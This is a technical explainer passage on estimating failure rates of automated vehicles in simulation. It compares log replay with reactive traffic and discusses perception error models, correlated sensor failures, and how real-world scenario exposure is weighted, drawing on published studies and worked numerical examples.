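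Li and colleagues say they did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. The simulated cars respond instantly, although AETHER's pedestrians have a reaction time. The fall from 195 to 9 shows that attentive followers who react instantly would have avoided nearly all those crashes, but some human followers would not. When the researchers replaced their traffic with a few IDM vehicles, the outcome changed in about half of the simulations, compared with 5 to 6 percent when they reran a simulation unchanged. The replacement changed the amount of traffic as well as its behaviour.

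Baidu, which operates robotaxis, found a similar pattern with its own driving software. In *Apollo World* (2026), the software avoided collisions in 92.32 percent of ordinary scenes with log replay and 98.94 percent with learned road users. The learned road users removed 86.54 percent of the replay collisions, which implies that they added new ones in only about 3 scenes per 10,000. But their training penalised collisions heavily, so they may have prevented some that would have happened with real drivers.

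In a separate test on dense traffic, Baidu's researchers used the same model but made the simulated drivers more or less aggressive. The rate of collisions with the automated vehicle was 2.1 percent with the most conservative setting, 3.8 percent by default and 15.6 percent with the most aggressive one. To use any of these as a failure rate, engineers would need to know how often real drivers behave in each way.

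### Whether planner rankings change

Rankings could be reliable even if the rates are not. Peng and colleagues tested this by running eight planners in nuPlan, first with IDM traffic and then with learned traffic. In the learned version, only the vehicles that interact most with the agent react to it, and the rest follow the recording. The table shows the scores of four planners and the recorded human driver on a set of difficult scenes. Scores are out of 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

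| Driver | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two PDM planners ranked highest with IDM traffic, but the two planners trained on human driving overtook them with learned traffic. On a random set of scenes, the PDM planners stayed ahead with both kinds of traffic.

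Peng and colleagues take the result as evidence that learned traffic is fairer. The human driver's low score in IDM traffic supports this view, because careful human driving should not score so badly. However, each kind of traffic may favour planners that resemble it. PDM-Closed builds on the IDM, and Karnchanachari and colleagues had warned that IDM traffic might give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of neural network as the learned traffic. The human driver also has an advantage in learned traffic, because much of that traffic repeats what happened around the same driver in the recording.

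The change in score also doesn't directly measure a change in failures. With learned traffic, PlanTF scored higher than PDM-Closed but avoided major failures, such as severe collisions and leaving the road, in slightly fewer scenes (79.4 percent against 80.9 percent).

In three comparisons, planners ranked the same under log replay and IDM-based traffic. This held for Karnchanachari and colleagues' four planners and Li and colleagues' four, although adjacent planners in AETHER were too close to separate. *REINS* (2026) replayed German motorway recordings and switched vehicles within 50 metres of the agent to the IDM. Its planner's collision rate rose from 6.12 to 6.94 percent, and the strongest competitor's rose from 12.78 to 15.36 percent, so reactive traffic doesn't always reduce collisions. These few studies suggest that the choice between two reactive models can affect a ranking more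 than the choice between replay and reactive traffic.

### The case for replay

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, trained their driving model with reactive road users but tested it with log replay. They argue that if traffic in a test were reactive, the results would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the agent's performance. Replay also gives every team the same test, which makes results reproducible.

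In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose replay for a benchmark of 800 scenes at 15 junctions in Beijing. They considered reactive models immature, unstable at dense junctions and too slow for scenes with many road users. They also pointed out that no robust criteria exist for checking whether interactions are realistic.

These are good reasons to use replay for finding faults and comparing similar versions. While the agent stays close to the recorded path, replay is also more realistic than any model, because the other road users did behave that way. Replay keeps the errors of a learned traffic model out of the score, but it adds the error of assuming that nobody reacts, which grows as the agent departs from the recording. That error can also help the agent. Yadav and Meisen note that a planner can wait for a gap that is certain to appear in the recording instead of negotiating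 for space.

Replay also restricts how precisely engineers can estimate a failure rate. If the agent and simulator are deterministic, repeating a scene adds no information, so the number of recorded scenes determines the sampling error. By the 3/n limit given earlier, 10,000 independent scenes without a collision only rule out failure rates above about 300 per million scenes.

### Choosing, and correcting the failure rate

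A reasonable procedure uses both kinds of traffic:

1. Run all scenes with log replay and record when the agent's position or speed first differs enough that another road user would probably have responded. Treat everything before that moment as valid.
2. Continue each scene from that moment with reactive road users, including scenes where replay produced no collision, because replay can hide faults as well as create them.
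3. Check the reactive model on cases where real drivers had to respond to something unexpected, such as a close cut-in. Compare their reaction times and braking with the model's, and look for yielding that is too frequent as well as too rare.
4. When comparing planners, use at least two reactive models of different types, and don't rely on one that resembles a planner in the test.
5. Report collisions before and after any filtering, with the rule for deciding which ones to discard.

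Engineers who use only log replay usually discard the collisions that the agent did not cause. This removes a large overestimate of the failure rate but can introduce a smaller underestimate. Suppose that, per million encounters, the agent causes 5 collisions and replayed cars hit it from behind 10,000 times. If real drivers would also have failed to stop in 1 in 1,000 of those rear-end cases, the true rate is 15 per million. The unfiltered rate of 10,005 is 667 times the true rate, and the filtered rate of 5 is a third of it.

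The rule for assigning fault can make this worse. In the lane-change example, a faster car hits the agent from behind, so the agent would not be at fault under AETHER's rule, even though it had pulled out only 10 metres ahead of the car. An agent could repeatedly cut in dangerously without affecting its filtered failure rate.

Filtering also affects the denominator of the failure rate, whether that is miles or scenes. If engineers keep a discarded scene in the total, they treat it as safe, although the agent never had a valid chance to complete it. If they remove it, the remaining scenes are mostly those in which the agent drove like the recorded human. Counting only the distance driven before the replay became invalid avoids treating untested driving as safe, but the estimate still omits the most interactive parts of the scenes unless engineers simulate them with reactive traffic.

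Engineers can also replace each discarded collision with the probability that a real driver would have crashed. In the junction example, a follower who brakes at 3 m/s² hits the agent only if they take more than about 2.6 seconds to react. If 1 in 500 drivers is that slow, the scene should add 0.002 collisions to the total. Log replay adds 1 without filtering and 0 with it.

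## Modelling perception errors

Replay and reactive traffic models determine where the other road users are, but the agent acts on its perception system's list of objects, which contains errors. The system may miss a pedestrian, report a car that does not exist, or place a real car two metres too far away. The Autoware crash rates given earlier do not account for these errors.

### Simulating sensors or adding errors to the object list

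Engineers can simulate raw sensor data, such as camera images and distance measurements from a lidar (laser scanner), and run the agent's real perception software on it. Or they can take the true list of objects from the simulator, add errors with a perception error model, and pass the result to the planner.

With simulated sensors, the errors come from the actual software and include kinds that nobody thought of modelling. But rendering is slow, and simulated images differ from real ones, so the software may miss objects that it would recognise on the road, or the reverse. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, add that engineers must simulate all the sensors consistently with one another. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving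 Stack* that a perception error model saves the computation needed to run large neural networks as well as to render images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument, from a study of emergency braking, that photorealism may be unnecessary if the errors have the right distribution, but that distribution is difficult to get right.

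Some newer agents have no object list to modify, because a neural network plans directly from camera images. Testing them requires rendered images, and how engineers render other vehicles can change the result. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao et al., 2026) tested one such planner, GTRS-Dense, in 3D reconstructions of nine recorded scenes. In separate runs of each scene, one other vehicle cut in, drove towards the planner's car, or stood still facing it. Each behaviour was tested with two sets of distances and speeds, for a total of 54 runs of 16 seconds each. A recording usually shows only some sides of a vehicle, so the reconstructed vehicle has missing or distorted surfaces when it moves differently than it did in the recording. RECAST instead generates a complete 3D vehicle from a single recorded image.

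With the original reconstructions, the planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs (22.2 percent). With RECAST's vehicles, it did so in 34 (63.0 percent). The other vehicle had the same motion settings and collision box in both cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 26 to 56 percentage points. Two other methods of generating complete vehicles gave 30 and 33 collision-free runs on the same background, so incomplete vehicles probably caused many of the collisions. But Zhao and colleagues had no real drives for comparison, so neither result is a reliable collision rate for the planner, even in these three situations.

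### Building the model

To build a perception error model, engineers run the perception software on recorded sensor data and compare its output with the ground truth, which usually consists of boxes that human annotators have drawn around every object. They then go through six steps:

1. Match each detection to a true object, using a rule for how close the two must be.
2. Count the true objects without a detection, and estimate the probability of a miss.
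3. Count the detections without a true object, and estimate how often false objects appear, where, and for how long.
4. Fit a distribution to the errors in position, and in speed if the planner uses it, for the matched pairs.
5. Repeat these estimates for different distances, degrees of occlusion and weather conditions.
6. Estimate how errors persist from one frame (one processing cycle) to the next.

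The rule for matching detections to real objects affects which perception errors are recorded. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, require the area or volume shared by the detected and true boxes to be more than half of what they cover together. A car 4.5 metres long fails this test if its detection is more than 1.5 metres too far forward or back. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, allow a distance of up to 10 metres. If the system reports a car two metres too far away, the first rule records a miss and a false object, while the second records a detection with a position error. Both descriptions are usable, but a simulation that follows the first rule and leaves out false objects treats a slightly misplaced car as undetected.

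Zhu and Feng leave out false objects on the grounds that they are rarer than misses. The difference is small in their real lidar data, where the detector produced 2.65 false objects and 3.30 misses per frame. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a false object causes unnecessary braking, while a missed object means the car must brake harder once it finally detects it. A model without false objects can't produce a crash in which the agent brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it.

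Piazzoni and colleagues built their model from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from Boston and Singapore. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the recordings. They divided the area around the car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, and distinguished four levels of occlusion. Each combination of sector, ring and occlusion level has seven parameters: two for the chances of losing and regaining an object, and five for a Gaussian distribution of the errors in distance and angle. The model does not include false objects or the effects of weather.

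They fitted separate models for a camera, a lidar, and all the sensors together, and ran Apollo's planner 500 times with each model in three scenarios. With the camera model, the car came within one metre of an obstacle in 99.2 percent of runs with a jaywalking pedestrian, 61.6 percent of runs behind a slow car, and 59.0 percent of runs with both. This never happened with the other two models. By the 3/n limit, 500 runs without an event only rule out rates above about 0.6 percent, so the test can separate a bad sensor set from better ones but can't show that the better ones are safe. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did. The failures came from its large position errors, which a comparison of detection rates would have missed.

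### Misses that last

Suppose a system processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If each miss instead continues into the next frame with probability 0.8, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 1 in 75. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres during those ten frames. Over a ten-second approach, the chance of at least one run of ten misses is more than one in five if misses persist in this way and about 1 in 120 million if they are independent. The detection rate does not distinguish the two cases, because 10 percent of frames are missed in both.

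The probability that a miss persists from one frame to the next is meaningful only if the time between frames is also given. Annotators label nuScenes twice a second, so a miss that continues with probability 0.8 from one labelled frame to the next lasts 2.5 seconds on average. If engineers use the same probability in a simulation with ten frames a second, the average miss lasts half a second.

An earlier study, *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection separately while a car driven by Apollo followed another car. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 percent and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a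 low detection rate.

Short interruptions in tracking can also be dangerous. In another test, the system detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the detection as a new object. When this happened in about half of the frames, the planner could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues based this test on the failures behind a March 2018 crash in which an experimental automated car killed a pedestrian. A perception error model therefore has to include errors in tracking an object's identity as well as errors in detecting it.

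A model with a constant probability of persistence may still underestimate how often the longest gaps occur. In the example above, the chance of missing a pedestrian for five straight seconds is about 2 in a million. If 1 in 10,000 pedestrians is invisible to the system during the whole approach, perhaps because of dark clothing, the real figure is about 100 in a million. The table-based traffic model has the same weakness with reckless drivers. Modelling the cause of the misses can help. Zhu and Feng predict misses from each vehicle's size, its position and the vehicles that block the view of it. These change slowly, so the predicted misses will also tend to last.

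### Comparing error models by what the planner does

Piazzoni and colleagues argue that a perception error model is valid only if the agent behaves as it would with the real perception system. Wong and colleagues tested this directly, using 6,500 recorded scenes from North American cities. They gave two planners the output of either a real perception system or one of five error models. The first planner, ACC, only does car-following, while the second, PLT, also chooses manoeuvres such as lane changes. The real system also predicts where each object will move over the next three seconds, so the error models include errors in those predictions.

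The simplest model adds no errors. The second adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size and removes objects at random, at the observed miss rate. The third, "Multimodal" noise, replaces the Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the real errors. The fourth, ActorNoise, predicts each object's errors from its size and movement. The fifth, ContextNoise, is a neural network that receives the whole scene, including the map and the areas hidden from view, and can also produce false objects.

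| Error model | Difference in PLT's path after 3 s | Difference in ACC's path after 3 s | PLT collisions reproduced | Total PLT collisions relative to real perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 9.5 cm | 25.2 cm | 58% | 0.68 |
| Gaussian | 15.9 cm | 79.9 cm | 93% | 2.6 |
| Multimodal | 18.0 cm | 64.9 cm | 94% | 3.7 |
| ActorNoise | 7.0 cm | 20.0 cm | 64% | 0.74 |
| ContextNoise | 5.6 cm | 17.6 cm | 74% | 0.88 |

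The last column is calculated from the two overlap scores that Wong and colleagues report for the sets of scenes with collisions. Assuming perfect perception makes the estimated collision rate about a third too low, and assuming Gaussian noise makes it 2.6 times too high. The multimodal noise fitted the real errors but did about as badly as the Gaussian noise, so the shape of the distribution was not the main problem. Both noise models probably fail because they make a nearby, clearly visible car disappear as often as a distant, half-hidden one, whereas real systems rarely miss the nearby car.

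ContextNoise comes within 12 percent of the real collision total, but partly because its errors cancel. It fails to reproduce 26 percent of the real collisions and adds false ones equal to 14 percent of the real total. The comparison also covers only three seconds of planned motion, so it provides little evidence about long gaps. ContextNoise produces one fixed output for each scene, while a failure-rate estimate needs the probability of every possible output, including rare ones.

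Zhu and Feng score their model without a planner. The model gives a randomly chosen detected vehicle a higher detection probability than a randomly chosen missed one 94 percent of the time on simulated lidar data and 86 percent on real data. This score depends only on how the model ranks vehicles, so halving every miss probability would not change it.

### Sensors that fail together

Most automated vehicles combine several sensors so that one can detect what another misses. Suppose that two sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object once in a million. If 1 percent of each sensor's misses have a cause that blinds both, the probability is

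0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 11 in a million

The shared cause accounts for 10 of the 11. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after β, the share of failures that have a common cause.

The sensors can also fail together without any fault that disables both. Suppose it rains heavily in 1 percent of encounters, and each sensor then misses 5 percent of objects. In other weather each misses about 1 in 2,000, so each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same object about 25 times in a million, whereas multiplying the two overall rates gives 1 in a million.

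*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other shared causes. Software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can misalign the objects detected by different sensors while each sensor appears healthy. The neural networks that interpret the data may also share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors between networks, even when they used different data sources, although its tests did not cover sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that sensors fused into one channel are redundant but not independent, and argues for separate channels that can each operate the car.

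### Using independence to reduce testing

BMW used separate channels for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the system's safety assessment, with illustrative numbers. In the paper's simplified design, a camera, a lidar and a radar channel each decide whether to brake, and the car brakes if at least two agree.

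Their first example has 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times. They estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), which avoids an estimate of zero, and get p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two channels fail is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 11 in a million

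Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to give the same estimate. Independence therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

The 1,000 encounters are too few to confirm that assumption. Even if no two channels failed together in any of them, the 3/n limit would only rule out a joint failure rate above 3,000 per million, about 270 times the estimate. A shared cause that occurred once in 91,000 encounters would double the failure probability, and the test would have about a 1 percent chance of including it.

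Stricter targets depend even more on the channels failing independently. For a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, Werling and colleagues set a limit of 1 failure in 2 million encounters. Three independent channels would meet this limit if each missed the vehicle in no more than about 1 in 2,450 encounters. But if 1 in 1,000 of each channel's misses came from a cause that made all three miss at once, that cause alone would account for about 80 percent of the allowed failures.

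Werling and colleagues call the pedestrian calculation a first analysis and warn that using different types of sensor reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. Radar and lidar, for example, both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background. They therefore estimate performance separately for each scenario and model the factors that affect several sensors. When they simulated the blocked lane, higher speed reduced the detection distance of all three channels and lengthened the braking distance. The estimated injury rate was about ten times the budget for all scenarios combined, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

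The example leaves out some of the dependence between channels. All three channels use the same estimates of the car's speed and the lane's position, and Werling and colleagues neglect errors in both for simplicity. They also assume that complete detection failures are independent, which they justify by using different sensors and training each channel on a separate dataset. Separate datasets prevent the channels from learning the same labelling mistakes, but if none of the datasets includes overturned lorries, all three channels may fail to recognise one.

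### Evidence for independence

The most direct evidence would be a count of joint misses in encounters where all the sensors observed the same object. To rule out a rate above 11 in a million, engineers would need about 270,000 independent encounters without one, more than the whole-system test that the independence assumption was supposed to replace. Other evidence takes less data, but each kind leaves out some shared causes:

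- Engineers can compare detection distances, which every encounter provides. If two sensors' distances follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.25, and each sensor fails in its worst 1 in 1,000 encounters, joint failures are about ten times as common as under independence. A thousand encounters are enough to detect such a correlation, but not a software fault that stops both sensors once in 100,000 encounters.
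- Tests in deliberately difficult conditions, such as spray, low sun or stationary objects, make failures common enough to count together. Their results apply only to the causes that engineers thought of testing.
- Cars in use can record every disagreement between channels. If one channel detects an object and the other two don't, later review can show whether two of them missed a real object. When all three miss it, there is no disagreement to record.

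Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of common-cause models are hard to estimate from rare failures. Where the evidence is weak, engineers can reweight or rerun the simulation to report the failure rate for several values of β, instead of setting β to zero.

### Errors in the labels

A perception error model measures the difference between the software's output and the labels, so it includes the annotators' mistakes. Suppose that the perception system misses 1 object in 10,000, and that 1 in 1,000 labelled boxes contains no real object. About 91 percent of the recorded misses are then labelling mistakes. Checking every recorded miss by hand would correct this, but it would not reveal pedestrians who are so hard to see that both the annotator and the software overlook them. The data record no miss for these pedestrians, so the estimated miss rate is too low for the people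 whom the car is most likely to hit.

Errors in position labels increase the measured spread of perception errors when the two are independent. If the perception error has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the labelling error one of 10, the measured standard deviation is about 22.4 centimetres. For an agent that fails when the perception error exceeds 4.5 times this measured value, a Gaussian model overestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 14. But if annotators draw their boxes from the same faulty lidar points that the software uses, the two errors partly cancel and the model underestimates the failure probability.

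Filling in missing labels adds another error. Wong and colleagues also tested their models on nuScenes, interpolating linearly between its half-second labels. For a car braking at 6 m/s², the interpolated position can be off by up to 19 centimetres. Zhu and Feng's lidar detector, trained on the same dataset, had an average position error of 18 centimetres for cars, so during hard braking the label can be as wrong as the detection. A reference that does not depend on the car's sensors avoids some of these problems. Piazzoni and colleagues mention a study that filmed traffic from drones, and on a test track engineers can measure a dummy's position directly.

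Engineers also need recordings that the perception software was not trained on, because its errors are smaller on its training data. Wong and colleagues used half of the nuScenes training scenes for the perception system and the other half for the error models.

### Conditions missing from the data

Even with perfect labels, a model can only reproduce errors from conditions in the recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues smooth their estimates, so a zone without data receives the average of its neighbours. This is reasonable for a gap between two well-measured zones, but a user of the model cannot tell which estimates have no observations behind them. There may also be no suitable neighbour. Data from clear weather and light rain, for example, do not show how a lidar performs in dense fog. If 1 in 1,000 encounters happens in such fog and the system misses 10 percent of pedestrians there, fog adds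 100 misses per million encounters.

Engineers can create some of the missing conditions on a test track, but they need to test them in combination. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the angle of a stopped vehicle affects the detection distance only at high speed. When they changed one factor at a time from a low-speed starting point, they found no significant effect of the angle in 100 trials. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors revealed the effect in 96 of 100 trials.

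For extreme weather, Werling and colleagues assume that the car recognises the conditions and hands control to the driver or stops safely. The failure rate then depends on how reliably the car recognises them, which needs its own error model. After release, a BMW team also looks for places where the cars make unusually many emergency stops. This can reveal conditions in which the system detects a problem, but a car will not make an emergency stop for a pedestrian it has not detected.

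## Weighting scenarios by real-world exposure

A failure probability often applies to one kind of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. To get a failure rate per kilometre or per hour, engineers multiply each probability p by the exposure e, which is how often the agent meets that situation, and add up the results:

failure rate = e₁ · p₁ + e₂ · p₂ + …

Suppose an agent meets a car cutting in every 10 km and a wrong-way driver every million km.

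| | Encounters per 100 million km | Chance of a crash | Crashes per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Wrong-way drivers | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

Wrong-way drivers account for ten elevenths of the crash rate. If they are three times as common as the engineers assumed, the rate nearly triples, from 11 to 31. Tripling the frequency of cut-ins would raise it only to 13.

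Exposure to wrong-way drivers matters more than exposure to cut-ins, but it is harder to measure. Estimating either rate with a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 independent encounters, which means 1,000 km of recordings for cut-ins and 100 million km for wrong-way drivers. A million km of recordings has a 37 percent chance of containing no wrong-way drivers.

To estimate risk instead of a crash rate, engineers also multiply by a measure of severity, such as the probability that a crash causes a serious injury. If that probability is 1 in 2 for wrong-way crashes and 1 in 100 for cut-in crashes, wrong-way crashes cause 99.8 percent of the serious injuries.

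### From recordings to a rate

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, distinguish a scenario category, which describes a situation in words ("another car cuts in"), from a scenario, which describes one case by its numerical parameters, such as the gap and the two cars' speeds. A failure rate applies only to a stated operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and times of day for which the developers designed the system.

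De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) worked through the whole calculation for a car with adaptive cruise control in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*. They used 63 hours of data from 20 drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times.

1. **Find the scenarios.** Software labels what each recorded vehicle is doing and searches for combinations of labels. A cut-in, for example, is a vehicle that becomes the leading vehicle while changing lane.
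2. **Count them** and divide by the hours of driving.
3. **Choose the parameters.** For cut-ins, these were the gap and the speeds of both cars.
4. **Estimate their joint density**, since gaps and speeds may be related.
5. **Sample and simulate.** The researchers ran 10,000 plain simulations, then sampled more heavily around the 200 with the shortest times to collision.
6. **Weight the results.** They applied importance weights, then multiplied by the chance of injury in each crash and by the exposure.

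The simulated human driver could take over from the cruise control in an emergency. The table gives the expected number of moderate or worse injuries with and without this backup. The number without it was calculated from the published values.

| Category | Encounters per hour | Injuries per million hours, with backup | Injuries per million hours, without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.7 | 230 |
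| Cut-in | 4.71 | 17.5 | about 18 |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.62 | 0.0008 | 98 |

Cut-ins cause three quarters of the injuries with backup, although braking by the car ahead is more than four times as common. They cause the fewest injuries without backup. Exposure alone is therefore a poor guide to which scenarios to test most.

Even the counts depend on the researchers' choices. The 2021 study found 1,300 cases of the car ahead braking. A related study, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022), found 1,150 in what appears to be the same 63 hours, probably because the rules for extracting or filtering the events differed. The higher count raises the estimated exposure by 13 percent. The difference in rules may also change the failure probability, because a looser rule usually adds harmless events.

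### Choosing the parameters

A simulation with too few parameters leaves out details that matter, but with too many, the data become too sparse to estimate a joint density. If engineers divide each parameter's range into ten intervals, two parameters give 100 cells and four give 10,000. Three thousand recorded cut-ins would then average 30 per cell with two parameters and 0.3 with four.

In the 2022 study, De Gelder and colleagues described each case of the car ahead braking with 53 numbers: 50 accelerations, the duration, the initial speed and the time gap. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most between events. Four combinations explained 90.4 percent of the variance. When they compared generated scenarios with recordings they had held back, four combinations gave the best match for braking and three for cut-ins. However, they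 note that the method smooths the accelerations, which could remove a brief moment of hard braking.

A direct test is to simulate each recorded event twice, once with the recorded movements and once with movements rebuilt from the parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, did this for three scenario categories, using 1,663 events from the highD motorway recordings. They ran each event with ten different starting gaps, because the recorded gaps would have produced no crashes. They used four models of a careful driver in place of the agent and checked for collisions, short times to collision and high brake threat numbers.

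UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, describes braking by the car ahead with an initial speed, a final speed and an average deceleration. This description generally missed many of the failures that the recorded movements caused. A description using five parameters from singular value decomposition did best. For cut-ins, treating the lane change as instantaneous usually added failures that didn't occur with the recorded movements, because it gave the agent less time to react.

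The study scores each description by its recall (the share of original failures that it reproduces) and its precision (the share of its own failures that also occur with the recorded movements). The combined F1 score is high only if both are high. For a failure rate, the ratio matters more:

failures with parameters / failures with recorded movements = recall / precision

A recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.8 give an F1 score of 0.53 but an estimated failure rate that is half the true rate. If both are 0.5, the F1 score drops to 0.50, but the estimated rate is correct because the missed failures and false alarms cancel out, though they may not for another agent. The best description varied with the driver model and the pass criterion, so engineers need to repeat the comparison for the agent they are testing.

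### Estimating the joint density

Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve around every recorded event and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/N) · [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − x_N)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the recorded events and K is usually a Gaussian density. Its width, the bandwidth, determines how much the estimate smooths the data. Engineers can choose the bandwidth by leaving out one event at a time and checking how well the others predict it. They can easily sample from the estimate by picking a recorded event at random and adding Gaussian noise to it, as de Gelder, Cator and colleagues (2021) explain in *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios*.

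Smoothing can make the estimated tail probability too high near the edge of the data, and usually makes it much too low far beyond the data. Suppose 1,000 values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the bandwidth is 0.3. On average, the estimated probability of a value above 3 is 1.5 times the true probability, because smoothing shifts some probability from ordinary values into the tail. The largest of the 1,000 values is typically about 3.2, and nearly all the estimated probability above 4.5 comes from the bell curve around it. That probability is about 7 in a billion, while the true value is 3.4 in a million.

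A normalizing flow starts with a simple random variable z, usually Gaussian, and trains a neural network to transform it into realistic parameters, x = f(z). The transformation must be invertible, so that engineers can calculate the density of any x:

p(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) · |det(∂f⁻¹/∂x)|

The last factor corrects for stretching. If f doubles every distance in one dimension, the same probability covers twice the length and the density halves. Flows work better than kernel estimates when there are many parameters, but their tails depend on the learned transformation. If that transformation can stretch distances only by a limited factor, a Gaussian input can't produce a power-law tail.

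*Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) applied both methods to 2,916 cut-ins from the highD dataset, describing each by the two cars' forward speeds, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and the distance between the cars. The researchers fitted each method 50 times, using between 10 and 100 percent of the data, then estimated how often a simulated careful driver would crash.

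| | Kernel density estimation | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to held-out cut-ins | Slightly better with 10% of the data | Clearly better with more than 30% |
| Fit to extreme cut-ins | Better with up to 40% of the data | About equal with more than 40% |
| Estimated crash probability | About 40 times higher | Lower |
| Time to fit all the data | 1.6 seconds | 95 seconds |

Nobody knows the true crash probability, so the study can't show which estimate is closer. The flow fits better overall as measured by average log-likelihood, but rare events hardly affect that average. The comparison on extreme cut-ins is more relevant, but its definition of "extreme" includes harmless cases, such as fast cars that cut in far ahead.

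With both methods, the estimated crash probability fell as data increased. For kernel estimates, de Gelder and colleagues attribute this to the bandwidth, which tends to be wider when data are scarce and so puts more probability in the tails. An agent can therefore appear safer just because engineers recorded more traffic. Refitting the kernel estimate to all the data gave almost the same answer every time because the method has no random element, so this consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

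### Uniform sampling over a range

In many tests, engineers specify only a range for each parameter and sample it evenly. This is useful for finding failures, but the share of failed tests does not estimate the failure rate in real traffic. Suppose an agent crashes in 1 of 100 cut-ins with a gap below 10 metres and in no others. If 1 in 1,000 real cut-ins has a gap that short, the agent crashes in 10 of every million cut-ins. If engineers instead sample gaps evenly between 5 and 100 metres, 5.3 percent are below 10 metres and the agent crashes in 526 of every million. Extending the range to 200 metres lowers this figure to 256, although neither the agent nor the traffic has changed.

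Importance weights correct this, as long as the range contains every gap that can cause a crash. But engineers need the real density to calculate the weights. Without it, according to the 2022 study, nobody can evaluate how the system would perform on the road.

Where ranges are necessary, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) base them on exposure, choosing the range so that cut-ins outside it occur less often than a set limit. With 4.71 cut-ins per hour and a limit of one per 5,000 hours, the range must contain all but 1 in about 23,600 cut-ins. The 63 hours of recordings contain only 297, so the ends of the range depend on an extrapolated tail. A limit on frequency can also exclude the most important events. At 100 km/h, the wrong-way drivers in the first example appear once in 10,000 hours, so applying the same limit to whole categories would exclude them, and with them ten elevenths of the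 crash rate.

### Overlapping and missing categories

If an event belongs to two categories, adding their rates counts it twice. The correct total is

rate(A or B) = rate(A) + rate(B) − rate(A and B)

De Gelder and colleagues suggest using the plain sum as an upper limit when the overlap is hard to calculate. This works only if the simulations include the overlapping events. In their case study, cars that cut in keep a constant speed, and cars that brake start at the cruise control's preferred distance. A car that cuts in closely and then brakes belongs to both groups, but neither simulation includes it, so the sum can be too low.

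Splitting a scenario type into narrower ones can also hide an excessive crash rate. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate of harmful events for each type of scenario. If the limit is 2 crashes per 100 million km and cut-ins cause 3, the agent fails, but it passes if engineers treat cut-ins from the left and right as separate types with 1.5 crashes each. A limit on the total crash rate across all types would prevent this.

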